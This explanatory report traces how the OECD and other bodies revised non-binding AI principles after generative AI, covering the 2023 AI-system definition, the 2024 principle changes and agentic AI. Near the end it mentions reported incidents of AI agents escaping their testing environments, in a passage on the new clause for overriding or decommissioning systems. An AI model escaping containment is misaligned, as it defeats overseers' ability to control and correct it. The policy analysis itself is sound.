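# How non-binding AI principles are revised when AI capabilities change unexpectedly

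## What non-binding AI principles are and what generative AI changed

Non-binding AI principles are written statements in which governments or international organisations set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. They create expectations that courts cannot enforce, and lawyers call such texts soft law. Most of the well-known ones date from 2019 to early 2023. They come from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies), the G20 group of large economies, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and several national governments. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write and answer questions on almost any subject, in late 2022, these bodies had to decide whether the wording of their principles still suited the technology.

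### Soft law and binding law at the OECD

The OECD illustrates the difference between soft and binding law because its founding treaty provides for both. Article 5 of the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* allows the organisation to take decisions that bind all members, make recommendations to members, and enter into agreements with countries and other organisations.

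The OECD has used these powers to develop about 460 legal instruments since 1961, meaning formally adopted texts, whether binding or not. The document that contains the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) briefly describes the types. A Decision binds every member except those that abstained when the Council, the OECD's governing body, adopted it. An international agreement binds its parties. A Recommendation is not binding, but it is a "political commitment", and those who accept it are expected to do their best to carry it out. The remaining instruments are mostly declarations from ministerial meetings and specialised arrangements on matters such as export credits.

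The OECD Council needs unanimity to adopt Recommendations and Decisions, though Decisions are rare. According to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), a member that dislikes a proposal usually abstains instead of voting against it, and the text then does not apply to that member. Later changes to the wording also need unanimity, so one government can block an update to a non-binding Recommendation.

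The practical difference between an OECD Decision and a Recommendation is probably smaller than their legal labels suggest. The OECD has no sanctions even for its binding instruments, as Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) points out, and relies on members comparing one another's performance. Only ignoring a Decision breaks an obligation under international law, but a government that ignores either one faces much the same consequence, embarrassment in front of its peers.

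Countries outside the OECD can also accept the AI Recommendation. The OECD calls everyone who has accepted it, member or not, an Adherent. The OECD's (2024) review of the Recommendation counted 46 Adherents in December 2023: the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD now lists 47.

The 2024 review offers two kinds of evidence on whether a text like this changes anything. The first is the amount of policy activity. The OECD asks national officials twice a year to report their AI policies, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the Adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017. This is weak evidence of influence, since many of these governments would have written a strategy anyway. The second kind is more convincing, because it shows legislators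 and treaty negotiators copying the wording. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the OECD's definition of an "AI system". Wording from a non-binding text can therefore end up in binding law, along with any gaps in it, which is one reason its exact words matter.

### The texts in force when ChatGPT appeared

The AI Recommendation contains five values-based principles for everyone who develops, operates or is affected by AI, and five recommendations to governments, which together make up the OECD AI Principles. As adopted, the values-based principles covered inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. An OECD committee agreed in May 2018 to convene experts, and a group of more than 50 people met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.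 The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, a year after the committee's decision, which is quick for an international text.

Less than three weeks later, ministers of the G20 (2019) attached principles from the OECD text to their own statement and described them as non-binding. This extended the wording to China, India and Russia, which had not accepted the OECD Recommendation. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the agency's General Conference adopted in November 2021, is much more detailed. It recommends that states act "on a voluntary basis" in eleven policy areas, from data to health, and deliberately offers no single definition of AI.

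National texts differ in kind as well as in length. Some are statements of values, such as the Japanese principles from the government-appointed Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI and the eight principles in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). Others are closer to manuals for companies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, now in its second edition, is meant to turn existing ethical principles into practices that a firm could adopt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does something similar for risk management. It came out about two months after ChatGPT, following a drafting process that included three workshops and two public drafts.

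The table lists the main texts by date. The dates for Japan come from a survey by CSIS (2025), a research institute in Washington.

| Date | Issuer | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2019 (second edition 21 January 2020) | Singapore, PDPC | Model AI Governance Framework | Voluntary practices for companies that deploy AI |
| March 2019 | Japan, Cabinet Office | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Seven principles for society as a whole |
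| 22 May 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on AI | Five principles and five recommendations to governments |
| 9 June 2019 | G20 ministers | G20 AI Principles | A non-binding annex based on the OECD text |
| August 2019 | Japan, Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | AI Utilization Guidelines | Guidelines on the use of AI |
| 7 November 2019 | Australian Government | AI Ethics Principles | Eight voluntary principles |
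| December 2020 | Korea | National AI Ethics Guidelines | Guidelines for all stages of AI development and use |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Values, principles and eleven policy areas |
| January 2023 | United States, NIST | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | A voluntary method for managing AI risks |

### What generative AI changed

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which produced text, on 30 November 2022 (Wikipedia, *ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI's announcement (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies. It then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored well. This procedure rewards good answers to whatever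 the user types and does not limit the system to a particular task. A model that people can use for many tasks its developer never specified is a general-purpose AI model.

Policymakers knew that such systems were coming when they wrote the older texts. In January 2020, the minister who introduced the second edition of Singapore's framework mentioned GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and remarked that its passages were hard to distinguish from human writing. Yet the framework itself is about "AI-augmented decision-making", and its examples are loan applications, fraud detection, product recommendations and medical diagnosis. It reasonably focused on what companies were doing with AI at the time. The difficulties came from four features of the new systems.

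Generative AI produces content, but the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The 2019 transparency principle used the same list. It said a person harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind the "prediction, recommendation or decision". That works for a refused loan, where there is an applicant, a lender and a list of factors, but it works badly when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. The victim may never have used the system or heard of the conversation, and no short list of factors explains why the model produced that sentence. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

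Generative AI systems also had no single intended purpose. The Australian Government's reliability principle is that AI systems should operate "in accordance with their intended purpose". A company can test a spam filter against that standard, but it is much less clear what the standard means for a system that one person uses to debug software and another uses to draft a letter. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the developer cannot foresee every use and the business that builds on the model cannot see how the developer made it.

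The older texts already addressed this in part. The OECD's 2019 safety principle covered "foreseeable use or misuse", and Australia's privacy and security principle calls for protective measures to account for unintended applications. But these phrases depend on someone being able to foresee the uses, which a general-purpose model makes difficult.

PDPC's framework describes a sequence in which a company considers using AI, decides how much risk it will accept, chooses how closely people should supervise the system, and only then exposes its customers to it. The framework is for organisations "deploying AI solutions at scale" and excludes firms that merely install updated off-the-shelf software containing some AI. With ChatGPT there was often no such organisation between the developer and the user, because OpenAI offered it free as a "research preview" that anyone could open in a browser.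 According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on the number of users in the first week and the highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million within five days. It is hard to blame government committees for not planning for this when the developer's own staff were wrong by a factor of ten.

Generative AI also let anyone misuse a capable language model by giving it instructions in ordinary language, without technical skill. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its filter for unsafe content would miss some cases. Earlier drafters of AI principles had considered misuse but mostly set it aside. PDPC listed AI falling into the wrong hands among the subjects its framework did not address. In Japan, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI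 raised intentional misuse under the heading of education, as something policymakers and managers should be aware of. By 2024 the OECD was treating misuse as a central concern, with cyber-attacks and convincing false content as its main examples. It also included unintentional misuse through human error or technical failure.

In the same review, the OECD concluded that the Recommendation remained "fit for purpose overall" and gave a solid framework for analysing generative AI. This conclusion should be treated with some caution, because the OECD was judging its own text and drew partly on a questionnaire to delegates from governments that had accepted it. The review also proposed changes affecting all five of the values-based principles. Still, the conclusion seems broadly right, since fairness, safety and accountability are as desirable for generative AI as for earlier systems. The parts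 that became outdated were more specific: what counts as an output, whose use a safeguard has to cover, and who is supposed to give an explanation to whom.

### The choices open to a drafter

Bodies with a text in this condition have responded in five ways:

- They can amend the text, as the OECD did when it changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and its principles in May 2024.
- They can reinterpret it, keeping the wording and issuing guidance on how it applies to the new systems, as UNESCO did.
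- They can write something new, as the G7 group of advanced economies did with the voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that is the subject of the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).
- They can add a companion document, which applies an unchanged framework to a new kind of AI, as the United States and Singapore did.
- They can issue a new version, as the Australian Government did in October 2025 with simplified guidance that built on its eight principles.

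How a drafter should update a set of principles depends partly on whether the text still fits and partly on who has the power to decide. Wording that leaves a new system out of scope is a serious defect, while wording that covers the system without mentioning it may need only an explanation. An agency that owns its text can move fast. PDPC, for example, published its second edition two days short of a year after the first, using feedback from companies that had tried it. UNESCO's General Conference asked for a recommendation in November 2019 and adopted one at its next session, in November 2021. At the OECD, the Digital Policy Committee prepares a draft and the Council has to agree to it.

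The older texts differed on when they should be revised. The Japanese council wrote that its principles "should be flexibly revised" as technology and society changed, but set no date. NIST called its framework a living document, gave it a version number, and expected a formal review no later than 2028. In 2019 the OECD Council told its committee to report on the Recommendation within five years, which meant by May 2024. That deadline was almost eighteen months away when ChatGPT appeared, and the OECD changed its definition of AI before the report was finished.

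## How the OECD updated its definition of AI in 2023

The definition of an "AI system" in the OECD's Recommendation determines what its principles apply to. The OECD Council replaced the 2019 definition on 8 November 2023, a little over eleven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and did not revise the principles until May 2024.

Governments had been working on the wording since 2018. According to *What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, they defined an AI system rather than AI in general because a system is a more concrete thing for a policy to refer to. They also drew no sharp boundary between AI and other software, since the features people associate with AI come in degrees and opinions about what counts as AI shift. For example, much of the public no longer thinks of optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, as AI, although it uses textbook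 AI methods.

### The two versions side by side

The 2019 wording in the table comes from Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a catalogue of AI definitions, and the 2023 wording comes from the OECD's current text.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | No mention | "from the input it receives" |
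| What the system does | "make" the outputs | "infers" how to "generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy and change | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

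The OECD says these edits were meant to clarify objectives, stress the role of input, cover content, replace "real" with "physical", and reflect that some systems change after deployment.

The 2019 definition required an AI system to have human-defined objectives. This fits a game-playing program or a simple classifier, whose developer writes the goal into the code, better than it fits a language model. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing and may not know what objectives are implicit in the training data. It was also unclear whether the definition covered a driving system that has a rule to stop at red lights but no code about avoiding accidents, or a recommender system that narrows down what a user wants only through repeated interactions. The 2023 wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", covers all of these systems.

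Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* interpreted the removal of "human-defined" as recognition that AI systems can learn new objectives. The OECD is more cautious. It accepts that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems, but holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development. The OECD's reading seems better for accountability, since a developer could otherwise cite the new wording to deny responsibility for its system's objectives.

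The earlier definition did not mention input. This probably left few systems out of scope, but it omitted something important about chatbots, whose behaviour depends heavily on what the user types. The OECD intends "the input it receives" in the updated definition to include input from people and from machines, though the definition does not name these sources. Input can be the rules, code and data used to build a system, or a prompt or search query it receives in use.

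Adding "content" made it clearer that the definition covered systems like ChatGPT. The 2019 list arguably covered them already, because a language model predicts the next word and its output is therefore a prediction. That reading is technically defensible, but few readers would describe a poem or a picture as a prediction. Other drafters had noticed the problem. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act already mentioned generating content in 2023, according to *International definitions of AI*, a comparison of legal texts.

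The OECD said it replaced "real" with "physical" to make the definition clearer and align it with other international processes. The change brought no new systems into scope. The old contrast between "real" and "virtual" environments also implied that virtual ones, such as a bank's payment system, were not real.

The 2019 text did not mention that some AI systems keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adapts to one person's voice, though it did not exclude them. This matters to regulators because a safety test done at release may no longer be valid once a system has adapted, so they need some assurance about every later version, whatever data it processes. *What is AI?* suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process so that, for example, a system that passed a fairness check does not gradually become biased.

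Two further changes may matter more over time, though the OECD did not list them among its aims. The 2019 definition had a closed list of outputs, but the new list is introduced by "such as", so it can cover outputs that nobody thought of in 2023. The verb also changed from "make" to "infers". The OECD uses inference here to cover both developers deriving a model from data and the finished system producing answers. Systems built by hand still qualify. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, gave the chess computer the rules of the game, but it found good moves largely by reasoning about how play might continue.

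### From committee to Council in three weeks

The OECD's digital committee began preparing its five-year report on the Recommendation in 2023. During that work, it saw what the OECD called a "window of opportunity" to update the definition. It already had a group of experts to draw on, the Working Party on AI Governance, which it had set up in 2022. The committee and the working party approved a draft at a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

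On 15 December the committee approved an explanatory memorandum, from which *What is AI?* draws its examples. The OECD (2024) put the memorandum on its AI website on 5 March. Governments had agreed on the definition five weeks before they agreed on the explanation and almost four months before the public could read it, which was awkward for anyone applying the definition in the meantime. However, because the committee, not the Council, approved the memorandum, it can presumably update the examples without another unanimous Council decision.

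The OECD probably updated the definition early because legislators were about to copy it. The definition was also the easiest part of the Recommendation to change early, since it is two sentences long and governments could agree that generative AI was in scope without first agreeing on what its developers should do. But that does not explain the hurry, because the committee had to deliver its full report within seven months anyway.

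The OECD did not say what had opened its window of opportunity, and the evidence that it was the EU AI Act is circumstantial. The EU had aligned its draft of the Act with the 2019 definition, and the Act was in its final legislative stage when the Council voted. Digital Watch and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* both reported that the EU expected to use the revised version. The OECD's wish for "alignment with other international processes" also suggests that its delegates were watching negotiations elsewhere. If they had waited for the full review, the EU might well have written the 2019 definition's list of outputs into binding law, or invented its own wording.

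### How closely European law follows the OECD

The OECD noted in its 2024 review that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had borrowed the updated definition. Both altered the wording slightly but kept the explicit or implicit objectives, the inference from input, and the four outputs. The convention follows the OECD almost word for word, changing "can influence" to "may influence" and keeping the separate sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness.

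The AI Act moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main clause of its definition. It also keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD used in 2019 and dropped in 2023. The OECD's second sentence describes how AI systems differ from one another. On a plain reading of the Act, a system must have some autonomy to count as AI, but adaptiveness is optional because a system "may" exhibit it. The practical difference is probably small, because nearly every product that infers its outputs has some autonomy. Still, a company could face a slightly different test under the Act than under the non-binding OECD text on which the Act's definition is based.

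American texts were further from the OECD's new definition. A draft of the US defence bill for 2024 still used the 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives". The definition in NIST's risk management framework fell between the OECD's two versions. NIST had dropped "human-defined" and written "outputs such as" ten months before the OECD did, but it did not list content as an output and kept "real or virtual environments". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how eleven regulatory and policy texts deal with agentic AI, quotes the NIST definition. An OECD amendment changes such texts only if their owners decide to follow it.

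### Testing the definition on AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Few people were using agents when the OECD revised its definition, so they are a fair test of whether the new wording still works after a change that its drafters were not mainly thinking about.

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's own definition of AI. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, delegations from 16 countries contributed to the paper and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject in November 2025.

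The paper distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", terms that companies often use interchangeably. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD website's summary, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools where necessary. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable settings and with minimal supervision.

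The 18 sources in the comparison match the 2023 definition well. All of them mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference also came up frequently, though inference was often only implied. Only four sources mentioned input, perhaps because the writers took it for granted, since an agent could hardly respond to its surroundings without it.

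An agent's outputs are typically actions, which the OECD's list does not include. "Decisions" comes closest, but an agent that deletes a file or books a flight does more than decide. The phrase "outputs such as" leaves room for actions without another amendment. The 2019 wording would have had to be stretched to cover them, as it was for generative AI.

The definition does not cover several features that distinguish agents from other AI systems:

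- **Tools.** It does not refer to a system's access to other software, such as a web browser, a database or an email account.
- **Delegation.** It does not refer to agents dividing a task among themselves, although the memorandum recognises that some AI systems set objectives for others.
- **Duration.** A system that answers one question and a system that works unattended for a week fall under the same words.
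- **Agency.** The working paper uses this term for the capacity to formulate goals and adapt a strategy over time, as opposed to autonomy, which is acting without direct human involvement. A thermostat has autonomy without agency.

The Recommendation still covers agents despite these omissions, but they leave the definition unable to help a government that wants stricter expectations for agents than for chatbots. The working paper partly remedies this by dividing autonomy into four levels. At the lowest level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system acts only after a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person steps in, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement.

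Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a scale. They argue that a system becomes an agent through a change in its structure, when a developer gives a model tools and places it in a loop where it can act, observe the result and act again. In their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model with permission to change a database has a lot. They conclude that rules should focus on permissions, instructions and the code around the model, not on how sophisticated the model is.

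Osmond and Jego's point about structure is a convincing guide to where the risk lies, and the OECD's definition doesn't mention permissions or loops. But a scale can still be useful, because the same loop with the same tools can run with a person approving each step or with nobody watching, and the OECD's four steps measure that difference. Osmond and Jego also criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, for reserving "agentic AI" for systems that co-ordinate several agents, since a single agent with tools already carries the characteristic risks. The OECD draws a similar line, but the criticism has less force there because the OECD still recognises the single system as an AI agent. However, a rule that used the OECD's "agentic AI" as its threshold would miss single agents.

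So far, the OECD has responded to agents with research. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) followed the February paper in September and draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use these systems. NICT's *Agentic AI Project*, a timeline from the Japanese research institute involved in the work, lists workshops, draft reports and the two papers, but no proposal to amend the definition. Leaving the definition unchanged seems reasonable while agents remain within its scope. The February paper identifies classifying systems by tool access and level of autonomy as future work, which the OECD could do in guidance.

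### When changing only the definition is enough

A definition-only change suits a text whose duties still make sense but whose scope has a hole. It is also worth making quickly when other drafters are about to borrow the wording, because correcting a law afterwards is much harder. It needs agreement on few words, which is a real advantage in an organisation where one government can block an amendment. (UNESCO avoided the need for this kind of repair by declining to fix a definition in the first place.)

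A definition broad enough to last does little to distinguish between AI systems. The OECD's definition covers both simple and complex systems, and *What is AI?* acknowledges that regulators may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular use. The OECD also deliberately left liability out of the definition. If a business takes a freely available model, adds tools and connects it to a live database, the result counts as an AI system, but the definition doesn't determine whether the business or the model's developer is liable for the damage it does.

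Changing a definition does not update the duties that depend on it. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the OECD's Recommendation included "content" in its definition of an AI system, but its transparency principle kept the 2019 list of outputs. A person whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime was therefore no better placed to demand an explanation than before. The principle on safeguards still did not mention intentional misuse. Governments had agreed that the Recommendation applied to generative AI but had not yet agreed on what it required, and they rewrote the principles in May 2024 to address this.

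## How the OECD rewrote its principles in 2024

The digital committee's five-year report on the AI Recommendation is dated 24 April 2024, four weeks before the deadline. Ministers adopted the revised principles nine days later, on 3 May. According to the OECD, the committee both developed the report, through its Working Party on AI Governance, and proposed the new wording based on the report's conclusions.

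### What the review was based on

The OECD reviewed the ten principles one at a time. For each, it quoted the wording, listed what governments had done under that heading, and concluded that the principle still mattered but could benefit from some changes. The lists, drawn mainly from its database of national policies, include more than 300 initiatives on inclusive growth and well-being, about 290 on research and about 400 on the digital ecosystem. Examples include a German programme of AI projects for the environment and Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. The lists show that governments are active, but not whether the wording still works.

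In December 2023, the OECD sent the working party's delegates a questionnaire about difficulties in applying the principles, their continued relevance, and what governments had done to publicise them. The questionnaire also covered the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, using questions from a survey of G7 members.

Of the 46 Adherents at the time, 17 chose their top five opportunities and only seven chose their top five risks, from a list that the OECD had written in advance. Productivity came first among the opportunities, followed by healthcare and innovation. Cyber-attacks and disinformation came first among the risks, followed by bias and safety. The OECD presented the results on risks as the view of "most Adherents", but seven answers cannot show what most of the 46 thought.

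The OECD relied too heavily on this chart for one revision. It justified new wording on misinformation partly by the priorities that Adherents had expressed, citing a figure that does not exist in the document. It presumably meant the chart of risks, which had seven respondents. A fuller survey probably would not have changed the result, since the G7 had named the same priority and any OECD member that disagreed could have blocked the revision. The unanimous vote is much better evidence of what governments wanted than the questionnaire.

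The conclusion that the Recommendation was "fit for purpose overall" also depended on a somewhat circular argument. The OECD published three papers on generative AI in 2023, all using the principles as their framework, and then cited the papers' success as a sign that the framework was comprehensive. But the principles are so broad that almost any AI risk fits under one of them. It is harder for them to help someone decide what to do about a risk, and the governments that answered were less positive about this. Their main complaint was that the principles were difficult to turn into practical measures, and several thought the principles might not be enough without regulation.

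### The principles before and after

The table compares the five values-based principles as they stood until May 2024 with those in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last column is a judgement based on the reasons given in the review.

| Principle | Until May 2024 | Since May 2024 | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Mentions protecting natural environments | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Environmental policy |
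| 1.2 Human rights and values | Lists values to respect | Adds addressing misinformation and disinformation | Generative AI |
| 1.2 Safeguards | "human determination" | "human agency and oversight", and safeguards against misuse | Mostly generative AI |
| 1.3 Transparency | Factors and logic behind a "prediction, recommendation or decision" | Adds "content", data sources, and a system's capabilities and limitations | Mostly generative AI |
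| 1.4 Safety | No mention of overriding a system | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" | Debate about losing control of AI |
| 1.4 Safety | No mention of information integrity | Mechanisms to "bolster information integrity" | Generative AI |
| 1.5 Accountability | One sentence; traceability and risk management are under 1.4 | Includes traceability and risk management | Tidying |
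| 1.5 Business conduct | No mention | "responsible business conduct" and co-operation with suppliers and users | OECD work on accountability |
| 1.5 Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Adds human rights, labour and intellectual property; bias becomes "harmful bias" | Intellectual property: generative AI; the rest: other priorities |

The revised text still has five values-based principles and five recommendations to governments. Some secondary sources get this wrong. Agent Liability, a website with a compliance guide for companies, says the principles grew from five to seven, with new ones on security and information integrity. But security was already in the heading of principle 1.4 in 2019, and information integrity is a clause within that principle.

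The OECD's topic page summarizing its *AI principles* has the new wording of all five values-based principles but still has the old wording of the recommendation on research. Anyone quoting the principles should use the legal text.

### Misinformation and misuse

Generative AI prompted two additions on false information. Under principle 1.2, respect for human rights and democratic values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Under principle 1.4, mechanisms should be in place, where technically feasible, to strengthen information integrity. The OECD's review explained this term as people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and varied information, but the Recommendation does not include that explanation. Both additions require respect for freedom of expression. Governments disagree widely about what this means in practice, and the wording lets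 each decide for itself.

"Amplified" is an odd choice of word, because the OECD said it was worried about people using AI to create realistic false content as well as to spread it. The word fits a recommendation algorithm that pushes a rumour to more people better than it fits a model that invents the rumour. Most readers will assume that the clause covers both, but "created or amplified" would have removed the doubt.

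It is also unclear who has to act. The duty falls on "AI actors", meaning those who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including people who "deploy or operate AI". This plainly includes the developer of an image generator. A social network that hosts a fake picture made elsewhere is an AI actor only because it runs its own ranking system. It is unclear whether the person who typed the prompt was "operating" AI.

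The 2019 safety principle covered "foreseeable use or misuse", and that phrase remains. Principle 1.2 now also calls for safeguards against risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse, and does not limit these to foreseeable cases. This is an improvement for general-purpose models, but the phrase "outside of intended purpose" still assumes that a system has an intended purpose, so coverage of these models depends mainly on the two clauses on misuse.

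The OECD's example of a safeguard is "human agency and oversight". This works well against accidents, because an attentive operator can catch a mistake, but it does little against intentional misuse if the person overseeing the system is the one misusing it. Someone else must then provide protection, such as a developer who monitors accounts or trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the Recommendation mentions neither measure.

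The 2019 example was "human determination", which suggests that a person makes the decision. Oversight, in the new phrase, only requires a person to supervise. The new phrase is more realistic for a chatbot with millions of users, but it is arguably weaker for a decision about one person's benefits or job. The OECD did not discuss this difference.

### What people can expect to be told

The transparency principle changed more than the review's short explanation suggests. The OECD wrote only that the principle could be clearer about what information AI actors should provide, both in general and to people a system affects or harms.

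Some of the changes are clear improvements. Developers should now describe a system's capabilities and limitations, which is useful for chatbots that state mistakes confidently. The list of outputs now includes "content", so it matches the definition that governments had updated six months earlier. Information about a system's output can now include the sources of its data or input, which matters to anyone who wants to know where a model got a claim.

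The OECD also changed who should receive plain information about an AI system, and why. The 2019 principles called for plain information about factors and logic so that people harmed by a system could challenge the result. The 2024 version calls for plain information so that everyone affected can understand the output. People who are harmed should still receive information that lets them challenge it, but the text no longer specifies that this information should be plain. The terminology also changed from "outcome" to "output". *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports both changes in reverse, stating that plain information now supports challenging instead of understanding and that "output" became "outcome".

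The change from "outcome" to "output" helps with generative AI. When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person wants to dispute the statement itself, which is the output. With a loan application, the output may be a credit score and the outcome a refusal, and the applicant mostly cares about the refusal. The OECD gave no reason for the change, and it probably makes little difference in practice, but it shows that wording that suits chatbots can suit older systems slightly less well.

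A more important limit is that plain information is now expected only "where feasible and useful". This condition was not in the 2019 text, and the review did not propose it. It is sensible, since developers often cannot reliably explain in brief why a language model wrote a particular sentence. But it also gives companies an easy reason not to try, and the Recommendation does not specify who decides what is feasible.

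A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime is somewhat better off under the 2024 text than under the 2019 one. The accusation clearly counts as an output, and the person can expect information that helps to dispute it, possibly including where the model's data came from. The developer can still reply that no explanation is feasible. The transparency principle also does not commit the developer to correcting a challenged statement, though the safety principle comes close to such a commitment.

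### Overriding and decommissioning AI systems

The new clause in principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, and cited the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023 and the summits then planned in Korea and France.

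The adopted clause mentions neither loss of control nor humans. The introduction that the OECD publishes with the legal text refers to overriding systems "by human interaction", but those words are not in the Recommendation itself. *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the update on the OECD's AI website, describes the principles as addressing tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD examines in separate work on possible futures.

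The clause came out of a debate that many governments considered hypothetical, but it also covers everyday faults, such as a customer-service chatbot that starts insulting people. This was probably good drafting, because governments that doubted the loss-of-control scenario could support the clause for ordinary reasons, while it still covered that scenario for those that took it seriously.

The clause on overriding AI systems is vague. The OECD did not specify who decides whether behaviour is "undesired", and the developer, the operator and the public may want different things. It also did not specify who should build the override mechanisms. The clauses on safeguards and traceability name AI actors, while this one only says that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate". The accountability principle partly fills the gap by making AI actors answerable for all the principles according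 to their roles. It does not settle the hardest case, a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download. That developer can shut down its own copy but cannot override anyone else's. One reader could conclude that the clause does not apply to such a model, and another that the developer should not have released it.

Recent events have made the override clause look less hypothetical. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. It presents a guide for policymakers, which argues that governments cannot reliably estimate the probability of many AI risks and recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the capacity to adapt. An override mechanism fits that approach because it is worth having even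 if nobody can agree on how likely it is to be needed.

### The move to accountability

In the 2019 text, traceability (keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system) and risk management were part of the safety principle. The OECD moved both to the accountability principle because they apply to all the values-based principles and to every stage of a system's life. For example, a company needs records to investigate discrimination as well as safety failures.

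The move created no new duties, but it changed statistics based on the principles. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD principles to compare AI rules across countries. When they re-sorted the requirements to follow the new text, accountability's share rose to 32% without any new legislation, mainly at the expense of safety. The largest increases were in Canada and the United States. Anyone who uses the principles as categories for tracking policy over time needs to correct for this change.

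The additions to the accountability principle are more substantial. AI actors should now adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's established term for the standards it expects of companies, which includes co-operating, as appropriate, with suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, users and other stakeholders. The OECD gave hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of whom to involve. Under the 2019 text, each AI actor was expected to manage risk according to its own role. The new wording fits general-purpose models better because a business that builds on such a model depends on information that only the developer has, although the OECD doesn't specify how much the developer should share.

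The OECD also simplified its definition of an AI system's lifecycle, which supports this change. It called the new version substantively the same but clearer. However, the new version includes adapting "existing model(s) to specific tasks", which the old one did not mention. A company that adjusts somebody else's model for its own product now plainly takes part in the lifecycle, which makes it an AI actor. This seems more significant than the OECD suggested, given how many businesses use generative AI in this way. The OECD reported that negotiators of the Council of Europe's convention, who finished their text in March 2024, had already used the proposed lifecycle definition. Once again, another body borrowed the OECD's wording within months, this time before the OECD Council had adopted it.

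The intellectual property part of this principle owes the most to generative AI. The review described disputes over unlicensed material in training data, AI output that infringes copyright, and ownership of AI-generated work. The Recommendation addresses these disputes by adding intellectual property rights to a list of risks that AI actors should manage. It does not recommend that developers license material or pay for it. The OECD noted that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. This gap is not surprising, since governments were still working out their positions. The US Copyright Office, for example, had asked for public views only the previous August.

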